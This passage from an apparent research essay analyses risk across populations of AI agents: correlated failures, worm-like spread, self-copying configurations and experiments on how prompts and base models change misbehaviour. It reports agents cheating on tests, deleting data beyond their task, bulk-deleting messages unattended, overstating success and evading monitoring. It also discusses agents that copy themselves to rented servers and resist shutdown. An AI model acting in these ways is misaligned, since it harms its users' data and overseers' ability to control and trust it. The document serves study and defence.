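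The model includes downtime as well as failures, because broken machines have to queue for repair. Suppose one technician needs an hour per machine. If 100 machines fail on different days, the total downtime is 100 hours. If they fail together, the first is down for one hour, the second for two and the last for 100, for a total of 5,050 hours. The downtime from a joint failure thus grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, which is one of the ways of adding up harm compared earlier. A firm can reduce this downtime by preventing attacks, hiring more technicians or diversifying its software.

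For a pair of machines, Chen and colleagues prove that one copy of each program gives a less risky distribution of losses than two copies of either program when

(1 + *cg*)/(1 + *g*) < *m* < 1 + (1 − *c*)*g*

Here *g* is the chance that an attack which has brought down one machine also brings down a second machine with the same software. In the paper's notation it is π + ρ − πρ, where π is the chance that an attack brings down an exposed machine and ρ is the correlation between such failures. With *g* = 0.5, the condition gives these ranges:

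| Shared attacks (*c*) | Mixing is less risky if software 2's attack rate is |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 to 1.50 times software 1's |
| 0.5 | 0.83 to 1.25 times |
| 0.9 | 0.97 to 1.05 times |
| 1 | never |

Running a different program on each machine is better for the firm only if the two programs have similar attack rates, and the more attacks they share, the more similar the rates must be. If one program attracts far fewer attacks, the firm does better to put it on both machines. With a larger *g*, the rates can differ more and using both programs is still better, because two copies of one program are then more likely to go down together.

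Under this condition, a mixed pair can be preferable even if it has a few more failures, because fewer of them are joint. When attack rates differ, a mixed pair always has more failures on average than a pair running only the less-attacked program. The proof uses the name "second-order stochastic dominance" for its criterion, but the textbook version rules out a higher average loss, so the inequality is somewhat more favourable to mixing than the name suggests. The condition suits a firm whose main worry is a long repair queue.

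For agents, the two programs could be two base models, in which case *c* would depend on how many attacks work on both. They could also be two configurations of the same model. Then *c* might be close to 1 for attacks that exploit the model's tendencies and close to 0 for attacks on a skill that only one configuration has installed, so mixing could be nearly useless against the first kind of attack but worthwhile against the second. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) likewise ties the security gain from mixing operating systems to whether they fail differently.

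Chen and colleagues relate the attack rate *m* to market share, so it is not a fixed property of the software either. A firm that switches to a rare program may have a low attack rate, but if everyone else switches too, attackers have a reason to target that program. An unusual agent configuration may likewise be safe only while it stays rare.

### When an infection dies out

In the Chen model, attacks arrive from outside. Worms also spread from victim to victim, and variety can reduce the number of victims from this spread much more than proportionally.

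Let *R* be the average number of machines that one infected machine would infect if all the others were susceptible. If only a share *s* of them is susceptible, the average falls to *R* × *s*, because the other attempts reach machines that can't be infected. One infected machine leads to *Rs* new infections, those lead to (*Rs*)² more, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last if *Rs* is below 1 and larger if it is above 1, so the susceptible share has to be below 1/*R* for the infection to die out.

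If *R* = 3 and every machine is susceptible, one infected machine leads to 3 new infections in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. The thirteenth round would add more than a million if enough uninfected machines remained. If only a quarter of machines are susceptible, *Rs* is 0.75, and an outbreak from one machine reaches an average of four machines, including the first, since 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4. The machines that aren't susceptible therefore help protect those that are, much as vaccinated people help protect unvaccinated people.

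A similar argument gives the final size of a large outbreak. Let *z* be the fraction of susceptible machines that it eventually infects. If the attempts fall at random, each machine receives *Rsz* of them on average, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−*Rsz*). A susceptible machine escapes only if it receives none, so *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rsz*). With *R* = 3, solving this equation gives:

| Susceptible share | New infections per infected machine at the start | Share of the whole population eventually infected |
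|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 94% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 29% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.75 | practically none |

The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed would have cut this outbreak by more than two thirds but not stopped it. A 50% cap would stop a worm only if *R* were below 2. A worm that keeps scanning the internet until somebody cleans the machine can have a much higher *R*, and stopping one with *R* = 100 would require a susceptible share below 1%. Schneier's remark that two systems are little better than one is roughly right for very infectious worms but not for mildly infectious ones.

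An attacker can also raise the susceptible share by combining attacks. Nimda could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities, and a worm with one method for each operating system would find everyone susceptible despite the cap. Language models may make such combinations easier to build. A worm like Slammer carried the same code everywhere, so variety made its author's job harder, but a hijacked agent can read its targets' replies and adapt its message to each target. Variety in wording and persona is therefore probably a weaker barrier against such an attacker than the history of worms would suggest, though an agent that lacks a tool still can't be tricked into using it.

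Susceptibility is also less definite for agents than for computers, which to a first approximation either have a vulnerability or don't. A model has an elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 25% for every agent, a single message affects a quarter of them, and ten independent attempts affect about 94%. If instead a fixed quarter of the agents were susceptible, ten attempts would still affect only that quarter.

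### Why unequal contacts help an infection

The threshold above assumes that all machines have about the same number of contacts, but operators' choices make this number vary widely among agents. One agent might answer its owner twice a day, while another checks a discussion site every half hour and posts to thousands of readers.

Suppose that each agent has 10 contacts and an infected agent has a 0.3 probability of infecting each one. This gives *R* = 3, which falls to a safe 0.75 if only a quarter of agents are susceptible. Now suppose that the average is still 10, but 90% of the agents have 5 contacts each and the other 10% have 55. An agent with 55 contacts is eleven times as likely to catch the infection as one with 5, and it exposes eleven times as many others. Calculating *R* from the average number of contacts ignores this combined effect and therefore understates the danger.

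If contacts change constantly and form at random, the corrected formula is

*R* = *b* × (mean + variance/mean)

where *b* is the chance of transmission per contact and the mean and variance are those of the number of contacts. In the equal population the variance is zero and *R* is 3. In the unequal one the variance is 225, so *R* is 0.3 × (10 + 22.5) = 9.75. With a quarter of the agents susceptible, each early infection now leads to about 2.4 others, and the outbreak grows. The agents are exactly as varied in their susceptibility as before. Variety in their contacts has cancelled the protection.

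This kind of variety makes outbreaks easier to start, though not always larger. Agents with few contacts often escape infection, so a very infectious message may reach fewer agents in total than it would if all agents had the same number of contacts. Variety also lets defenders focus on the busy agents. In the example, making that busy 10% immune would reduce the number of others infected by each early case to about 0.17, compared with about 2.2 if a random 10% were protected.

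None of this applies to failures that don't spread from agent to agent. The damage from a poisoned skill, for example, depends on how many operators install it.

### Malware in the wild

Real malware rarely spreads through a population alone. According to Crandall and colleagues, different malicious programs compete for machines, piggyback on each other to spread, and change as people copy them.

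Some worms attack other worms. Welchia attacked Blaster through the same vulnerability that Blaster used, and Dabber got into machines through a flaw in the file server that came with the Sasser worm. Worms can also spread viruses, mostly by accident. A worm that copies a program file from machine to machine may carry three or four viruses that have infected that file. The viruses change the worm's appearance, so detection software may no longer recognise it, and old viruses can become common again by spreading with a new worm.

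People also make variants of existing worms. Cabir, the first worm seen on mobile phones outside the laboratory, soon had versions named Cabir.A through Cabir.Z, as well as others such as Cabir.AA. Most variants of major worms are trivial edits, such as a new activation date or a new web address to attack.

Analysts who study a sample on a clean, isolated machine miss much of this. Many simple e-mail worms quit at once in such a setting because the date is wrong or there is no mail server. If a sample behaves unpredictably, analysts look for a similar one that doesn't, so the interactions go unrecorded. Most malware in the wild does not do exactly what its author intended.

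Crandall and colleagues tested for such interactions with two years of data from a honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks. They treated each attacking address as infected and inferred the type of infection from the port it probed (the numbered entry point for a type of network service). This gave eight "species", which they grouped into four pairs with similar targets, such as web servers. There were 1,453 "sites", each a block of 65,536 neighbouring internet addresses. They then compared which species occurred together at a site with what would be expected if the species did not affect each other.

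Similar species shared a site less often than expected by chance (p < 0.0001), which is strong evidence of competition. A test for the opposite pattern, which could arise if one species made another more likely or if some sites suited certain species, found no sign of it. That test had at most about an 80% chance of detecting such an effect.

Most of the competition was between malware that used port 135, such as Blaster, and malware that used port 445, such as Sasser and many botnets (a botnet is a group of captured machines under one attacker's control). Blaster made infected machines reboot repeatedly. Attackers who had captured a machine through port 445 often patched the Blaster hole to keep the machine stable and its owner unsuspecting, which is one explanation for the competition. The other is that network administrators who noticed the reboots probably tightened security in general,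 which shut out both kinds of malware.

The result comes from a single honeypot, and a port number is a crude way to identify a species. The test also couldn't have detected most of the piggybacking, because a virus inside a worm doesn't probe a port of its own. The finding that malware species don't help each other therefore applies only to the eight species.

The lesson about laboratories applies to agents most directly. A vendor that tests its default agent with an empty memory and no add-ons is testing the equivalent of a clean machine. Its customers' agents have months of notes, a dozen skills and other people's agents in the chat, and some failures will occur only with that whole combination. A harmful instruction can also piggyback on a useful skill, which will spread because it is useful.

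Competition between faults is more speculative. An agent that fails noisily, for example by sending the same message forty times, could prompt its operator to restrict its permissions, which would prevent a quieter and more serious failure. If so, an agent that never causes small trouble may keep its dangerous permissions for longer. The Windows data make this plausible but don't test it.

Slammer spread through a hole six months after a patch was released, because millions of owners hadn't installed it. By contrast, the provider of a hosted base model can change it for all its users within hours. That change doesn't fix downloaded models or remove a harmful instruction that an agent has already written into its memory, which only the operator is likely to find.

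### Configurations that spread by copying

A configuration can itself spread. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte. An agent with its owner's login for a cloud service could rent a server, install OpenClaw and copy its own files across. The new agent would have the same persona, instructions and memory. Some AI safety researchers worry that agents will copy themselves like this without anyone in control, and that the copies will evolve.

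Evolution by selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how often each variant is copied. Operators and agents create variation whenever they edit a configuration file. Copying these files provides inheritance, to the extent that behaviour depends on them. If some configurations lead to more copies than others, they become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to.

Suppose one agent in a million has a configuration whose numbers grow *w* times as fast as the rest in each round of copying. The ratio of this configuration to all others is multiplied by *w* every round, so it makes up half the population after about 20 rounds if *w* = 2, or about 145 if *w* = 1.1. How rarely the configuration arises by accident makes little difference, since starting from one in a billion would add only ten rounds when *w* = 2.

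This undermines an assumption behind both answers to the question of variety. The earlier calculations gave each configuration a fixed chance of being harmful and assumed that operators chose independently. Under selection, one rare configuration can end up on half a million agents, which then share its faults and can fail together. Variety produces the rare configuration, but copying it removes the variety that was supposed to limit the harm.

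The argument about self-copying agents is weakest on what happens after the first copy. Each copy needs a server and a supply of model responses, and somebody has to pay for both. Hosting companies can shut down servers, payment firms can block accounts, and the provider of the base model can refuse requests that look like those of a runaway agent. The shared model helps defenders here, because it lets them stop very different agents at a single point. Those who take the threat seriously reply that free hosting exists, that an agent might earn or steal money, and that it can switch to an open model that no provider controls. Shutting such agents down could therefore be anywhere from simple to very difficult. The Emotet malware is a discouraging precedent. Police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

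Agents may also pass on their traits less reliably than the argument assumes. A copy that moves to another base model keeps its text but may lose the habit that made it spread, and one that keeps rewriting its own files may gradually lose whatever worked. Even the argument's proponents expect harm more like that of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and stolen computing time, than anything close to human extinction. They made the argument in early 2026 as a forecast, before anyone had measured well how reliably such agents could carry out long tasks.

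People can copy configurations without any of these speculative steps. Operators install popular skills, paste in each other's SOUL.md files and start from templates. Developers also borrow from rival products, as the near-identical opening text in OpenClaw and Muse suggests. This copying selects for traits that people can see. If they can see that a configuration has caused trouble, they will avoid it and the population will become safer. But it is much easier to see that an agent is quick and amusing and rarely asks for permission than to see that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of emptying an account.

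Behaviour can also spread without files. In some experiments, agents start cheating after seeing a teammate do it. Copied text is easier to trace. A public directory such as ClawHub can count how many agents have installed a skill and withdraw it from all new users at once, but nobody can do this for a paragraph that operators share in chat groups.

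## Experiments on how configuration changes an agent's behaviour

Every calculation so far assumes that some configurations are more likely to cause harm than others, but an operator's edits might change an agent's tone and little else. In 2026 several research groups tested this assumption by changing the text given to a model, or by keeping the text and swapping the model, and counting how often the agent misbehaved.

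### A search for harmful configurations

In the largest of these experiments, Nöther and colleagues used a program called CONTRA and found a harmful configuration for 75.1% of 473 popular OpenClaw skills. For each skill, a language model first listed two to five harmful actions that an agent might take with it, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume, and rated their severity. Dropping the mild ones left 1,590 target actions.

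Each search begins with a freshly installed agent and an ordinary task. In every round, the program picks a configuration it has already tried, favouring those that brought the agent close to the target action, and makes five new versions, each with one file changed. The models that write these changes have instructions not to request the target action, hide commands in the files or use other tricks. The agent then runs with simulated tools, which return realistic results but don't delete or send anything. If the heartbeat file has changed, the agent runs unattended. Otherwise, another model plays the user, answering questions and granting or refusing permission. The search stops at the first success or after 25 rounds (125 configurations).

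A judge model reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent took the target action. It also rates the run's safety from 1 to 5, and only runs rated 3 or below count as successes. Without this second test, the judge counted actions that the user had approved. Its verdicts matched human ratings in 98.5% of 200 runs.

The searches succeeded for 39.2% of the target actions, after eight rounds on average. Severe actions were no harder to produce than moderate ones. The success rate was 33.8% for actions of severity 3 and about 45% for severities 4 and 5, although only 62 actions had the top rating. Changing a single file was enough for only 8.3% of the target actions, so harm usually required changes to more than one file. No successful configuration differed from the default in more than five files.

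In one of the successes, the agent had a skill for the chat program Slack. The search added a principle called "Digital Hygiene" to SOUL.md, which presented tidying up as one of the agent's core abilities and discouraged it from asking for confirmation. It also added a regular Slack clean-up to the heartbeat file. With both changes, the agent deleted messages in bulk. An operator who likes a tidy workspace could plausibly write similar instructions.

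Nöther and colleagues describe four causes that recurred across skills:

- **Ambiguous instructions.** The agent sometimes took a vague request in its most extreme sense and didn't check first, which led to mass deletions.
- **Mistakes with tools.** After sending a message to the wrong person, for example, an agent made things worse with a flood of follow-up e-mails.
- **Conflicts with safety advice.** Agents often followed the user's instructions over a skill's safety procedures without mentioning the conflict. One agent read a warning against an unsafe command, along with a safer alternative, and used the unsafe command anyway.
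- **Scheduled, unattended runs.** Agents were reluctant to contact the user during these runs, so they acted without approval. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% included a change to the heartbeat file.

The last of these is the easiest to act on, because an operator can require approval for risky actions during scheduled runs without working out which sentences in the files are dangerous.

The smaller trial covered five models and 77 target actions. The success rate was 39.0% for Gemma 4, between 32.5% and 46.8% for three other models, and 75.3% for Ministral-3-14b. All five are fairly small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

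The researchers also compared CONTRA with two ordinary attacks on a set of 100 skills. Asking the agent directly for the harmful action worked 1.3% of the time, hiding the instruction in a tool's output worked 7.8% of the time, and CONTRA worked 38.2% of the time. They conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one under attack. That conclusion seems too strong, because CONTRA had up to 125 attempts at each action, while the two attacks appear to have used no comparable search.

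### Existing and occurring

A search can't show how often operators write such configurations. Suppose that one in a million of the configurations people write would lead to mass deletion. A program that searches specifically for one and builds on its near misses might still find it within 40 attempts, and it might need just as many if the figure were one in a thousand. The 39.2% is the share of target actions for which the program found at least one suitable configuration, not the share of configurations that are harmful, so multiplying it by the number of agents in use would not give the number of harmful agents.

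Some of the configurations may also be less harmful than they look. CONTRA runs each one only once, and the same agent can behave differently from run to run. If an agent had a 1% chance of taking the target action whatever its files contained, 125 runs would produce the action at least once about 72% of the time, and the search would wrongly attribute it to the latest edit. In one of the Slack tests, the agent impersonated a user within two rounds without any change to its configuration. Repeating each successful run a hundred times would show how many of these configurations make harm likely and how many led to it once by chance.

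A failed search doesn't show that a skill is safe, because the program tried at most 125 configurations and tested skills one at a time, whereas real agents usually have several installed.

Records of real use come closer to measuring what happens in practice. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and of overstating success in around 2%. The programmers were using whatever configurations they happened to have, so these rates don't show whether the configuration or the base model was responsible. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

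### Personality, model and rules on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues compared thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. One agent kept the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it only in SOUL.md, four only in the base model, and four only in AGENTS.md. The changes to AGENTS.md varied how freely the agent could act and whether it kept its memory between sessions. Each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week. The table gives the lowest and highest value in each group, counting the default agent in all three.

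| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (SOUL.md) | 9–261 | 0–23 | 3–33 | 4–9 |
| Base model | 92–216 | 0–8 | 11–20 | 1–8 |
| Operating rules (AGENTS.md) | 66–93 | 5–19 | 5–11 | 4–11 |

Personality produced the widest spread in length, questions and disagreement. However, the researchers chose four personalities to be as different as possible, including one that should speak rarely and one that should argue, while they did not choose the base models for being talkative or quiet. The spread therefore partly reflects how extreme the personality instructions were.

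Wilson and colleagues also conclude that the model had surprisingly little effect on how many communities an agent joined. Their figures don't support this, since agents in the model group joined between one and eight communities, a wider spread than personality produced. Part of that spread may come from a small difference in procedure. The default agent's scheduled instruction was to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the instruction for the four agents on other models was only to engage with the platform.

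Because each condition had only one agent, the results could reflect chance events that week rather than a lasting effect of configuration. For example, an agent with no memory and little freedom joined eleven communities, and the researchers suggest that forgetting kept it from settling into habits. A second agent with the same files might have joined five. More importantly for risk, all of these measures concern style rather than harm.

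### System prompts for an e-mail agent

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured whether an e-mail agent, acting without asking anyone, would follow the link in a message or block it. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 2,000 synthetic e-mails. Half were phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords and the like.

The system prompt greatly changed how many phishing messages some models let through. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% when the prompt described a security-focused assistant, and 97% when it described an efficient one whose main concern was to avoid delays. The second prompt contained nothing malicious, and many operators would write something similar for a busy executive.

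In a smaller experiment, Litvak varied the system prompt and the user prompt separately. The user prompt is the text that accompanies each e-mail and asks for a decision. Each prompt was either neutral or security-oriented, giving four combinations. The figures are the share of phishing messages that the agent blocked.

| Which prompts were security-oriented | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
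| Neither | 45.1% | 52.8% |
| Only the user prompt | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| Only the system prompt | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | 93.1% | 85.7% |

On average, a security-oriented system prompt raised the share blocked by 32.0 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash and 37.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A security-oriented user prompt raised it by only 0.9 and 10.6 points, respectively. Litvak concludes that the persona in the system prompt matters more than the wording of the task.

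The figure of 0.9 is misleading on its own because it averages two opposite effects of the user prompt: a rise of 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and a fall of 12.8 points under the security-oriented one. When the system prompt already contained a warning, adding a second one in the user prompt made the agent worse at catching phishing. Few operators would expect this, and testing each edit separately wouldn't reveal it.

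The published averages suggest that the choice of model had a larger effect than the system prompt, although Litvak also claims that configuration had a larger effect than any other factor in the study. The average share of phishing messages that got through ranged from 7% to 55% across the six main system prompts, and from 3% to 67% across the 11 models with those same prompts. The standard deviation, which is less affected than the range by the larger number of models, is about 16 percentage points for the prompts and 22 for the models.

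The effect of a prompt depends on the model. An instruction that allowed the agent to override one of its checks raised false alarms by 2.6 points on one model and by 65 on another. Operators therefore can't assume that a prompt that works well on one base model will work well on another.

Even a good prompt can create a shared weakness. Litvak's best prompts told the agent to check whether the sender's web domain matched the domain in the link. With one such prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing messages with few false alarms, but it caught only 30.1% when attackers used the same domain for the sender and the link. Similar prompts also improved most of the other models, so operators who copied them from each other could end up with agents that miss the same attacks, even on quite different base models.

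### Scores that move while the gap holds

Other experiments found that the base model mattered more consistently. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score how well a chatbot supports its users' control over their own lives, for example by asking for missing information or by leaving important decisions to them. To check whether the scores depended on the system prompt, they ran nine recent models on 600 tests with no system prompt and with each of three different prompts. The first prompt asked for a helpful, accurate and respectful assistant, the second asked the model to support the user's autonomy, and the third asked it to follow requests directly and avoid caveats.

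The prompts about autonomy and directness pushed in opposite directions, with a difference of 6.5 to 21.1 points between them, depending on the model. The difference averaged 30.1 points on leaving important decisions to the user (51.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2), but only 2.8 points on correcting misinformation.

Two Claude models nevertheless took the top two places under all four prompts, at least 21.4 points ahead of the best of the other seven models. Even with its worst prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.3, higher than the 56.7 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the other seven, scored with its best prompt. The models in the middle of the ranking did change places depending on the prompt.

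The generic prompt asking for a helpful assistant changed scores by at most 3.9 points. Most operators' edits are probably closer to that prompt than to the two that researchers wrote to increase or decrease the behaviour. So an operator who gives an agent a name, a sense of humour and a list of favourite restaurants may change very little that matters for safety. But this may not hold for every model, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked far fewer clarifying questions after almost any addition to the query, even a request to be helpful.

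### Cheating rates across base models

The differences between base models are especially large for cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models in its cheating benchmark and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

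In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

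An operator who switched from the model that cheated most on this test to the one that cheated least would cut the cheating rate by a factor of almost 80 without editing any files. But the tracker gives only one rate per model, so it can't show how much a different system prompt would have changed that rate.

### Small edits to an agent's instructions

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested this, and their results differ sharply. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and recorded how often the agents tried to cheat, mostly by searching the web for a published solution. With no instruction about cheating, the agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of the challenges. A short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately reduced this to 18.6%. A stricter instruction, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure,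 reduced it to 8.5%.

With these small edits to a long set of instructions, the average share of challenges that agents solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the short instruction and to 34.4% with the stern one. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an earlier coding experiment in which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%.

Models responded very differently to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest cheating rate with no instruction, 65.2%, but dropped to zero under the stern one, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout. A ranking of these models by cheating rate would therefore depend heavily on the prompt, unlike the gap at the top of HumanAgencyBench. Under the stern instruction, far fewer agents searched the web, but seven models began looking for answers in the test system's files.

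The researchers ran each combination once, and they estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about 4 challenges out of 23. A cheating rate of zero is also uncertain, because an agent that cheats 12% of the time would still get through 23 challenges without cheating in about one attempt out of twenty.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found that an instruction helped much less. Their agents built statistical models from data that contained a planted shortcut, which raised the public test score but was useless on new data. A rule against such shortcuts reduced cheating from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the rule. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help.

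When two of the models were moved to different agent software, the cheating rate rose by 4.7 points for one and fell by 4.2 points for the other. Neither change was statistically significant. The agent software seems to have mattered little, at least for these two models and this behaviour.

It is unclear why a few sentences of instruction worked in one study and hardly at all in the other. The reason may be that looking up a published solution is a distinct act that an agent can easily avoid, while using a suspicious column of data is much closer to the agent's assigned work, and it had been told to aim for a high public score. If so, instructions will be least effective where the harmful action looks like a normal part of the job.

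Several models also appear in both studies, and their cheating rates differed widely between the two. With no rule against cheating, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 17.4% of the hacking challenges, one of the lowest rates, but on 73.9% of the data tasks, one of the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 13.0% of the hacking challenges and 66.1% of the data tasks. Within Prasad and colleagues' study, the rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across three kinds of task. The task an operator assigns can therefore matter more than the base model or the wording of the rules.

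Memory can change an agent's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a new problem after some had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on an earlier one. Of those agents, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty. Two agents with identical instructions could differ this much because of what each had seen before, and an inspector who read only the instructions would miss the difference.

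### How much of the risk lies in each layer

Four of these studies varied both the prompt and the base model. For each study, the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest averages among the prompts, and the same difference among the models. Each prompt's average is taken over all the models, and each model's average is taken over all the prompts.

| Behaviour | Difference between prompts | Difference between base models |
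|---|---|---|
| Letting phishing messages through | 48 points (6 prompts) | 64 points (11 models) |
| Cheating on hacking challenges | 25 points (3 prompts) | 48 points (22 models) |
| Cheating on data tasks | 6 points (2 prompts) | 55 points (7 models) |
| Supporting users' control | 14 points (4 prompts) | 42 points (9 models) |

The base model made a larger difference than the prompt every time, partly because each study tested more models than prompts, which gives extreme values more chances to appear. A low cheating rate can also mean that an agent barely attempted the work. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate on the data tasks, 20.8%, but it often ran no experiments, and it cheated in 46.8% of the runs where it ran any. Excluding runs without experiments for every model would shrink the difference between models on those tasks to about 30 points, still five times the effect of the rule.

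Averages over all the models also hide how strongly a single model can respond to its prompt. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o-mini by more than 96 points on phishing and Claude Opus 4.8 by 65 points on hacking challenges, shifts as large as the largest differences between models in the table. The choice of base model probably affects the average rate of misbehaviour in a population of agents more than the prompt does, but a few sentences in the prompt can matter just as much for any one agent if they bear on the harmful behaviour and the model responds to them.

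How much of the risk comes from base models and how much from configuration depends on how much each varies across the population. If every operator used the same base model, all the lasting differences between agents would come from their configurations and tasks. Base models would account for most of the differences if everyone kept the default text and used the agent for similar work. The experiments compare prompts that researchers chose for their contrast, and real operators' edits may be much milder on average.

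This comparison does not cover tools. CONTRA kept each agent's skill fixed, and the prompt experiments changed only text. Because limits on tools work on any model, an agent's configured permissions may well matter more for safety than its configured personality.

All these studies measure behaviour common enough to appear in a few dozen or a few thousand runs. A prompt that cuts cheating from 33% to 8.5% might not reduce a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions, and none of these experiments was large enough to test this.

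## Forecasting how often rare harmful configurations occur

Unlike CONTRA's search, a random sample of configurations can show how common harmful ones are. Suppose a vendor draws 1,000 configurations at random from a large population, tests each one and finds no harm. If a share *s* of the population were harmful, the chance of drawing 1,000 harmless configurations would be (1 − *s*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *s* is about 0.3%, so the vendor can be 95% confident that the harmful share is no higher than that. In a population of a million agents, that limit still allows for about 3,000 harmful ones.

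A good approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about 3 million. These figures assume that a single test always exposes a harmful configuration. If harmful configurations caused harm on only 20% of runs and the vendor ran each configuration once, 1,000 clean runs would still allow up to 15,000 harmful agents in a million.

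Kaur also calculates how much a clean result on a 520-prompt test should change someone's estimate of the harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result is strong evidence for 0.5%, because it is about 14 times as likely at that rate. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the test is almost useless for rare harms.

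Vendors fix the failures they find and keep testing, so they also need to know how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure. The standard estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate would be 0.6%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. The test sessions must still be independent draws from real use, or differ from real use in a known way.

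### Extrapolating from near misses

Two inputs can both produce harmless answers in a test even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure these elicitation probabilities and use the highest ones to forecast what will happen with many more inputs. Their method has four steps:

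1. For each test input, estimate the elicitation probability *p*, either by running the model many times or by computing how likely it is to write a particular harmful text.
2. Convert *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, 1 in 10,000 becomes −2.22 and 1 in 1,000 becomes −1.93.
3. Let *S* be the share of inputs that score above a given level. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a* × score + *b*, to the ten highest scores. The slope *a* is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
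4. The worst of *n* inputs should score close to the level that one input in *n* exceeds, where *S* = 1/*n*. Solving for that level gives score = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign before *b*, which is a slip.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three types. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with how language models improve during training. That is a weak argument by itself, so the case for the method depends mostly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

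As an example, suppose that tests of 1,000 agent configurations put the top 1% at a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 per run, and the top 0.1% at a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4, which gives the following forecasts:

| Configurations | Score of the worst one | Its chance of causing harm per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
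| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The last column shows the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues' term for the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the line gives a frequency of about 39 configurations in a million.

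Their third measure, the aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one failure if every input runs once. In the example, it is only about 0.5% for 1,000 configurations, so a vendor who ran each of them once would almost always see no failures. For the full population of a million, it is over 99%, even if configurations outside the riskiest 1% never fail and the worst one behaves well about 95% of the time.

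### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for help, and they computed the probability that each request would elicit one particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

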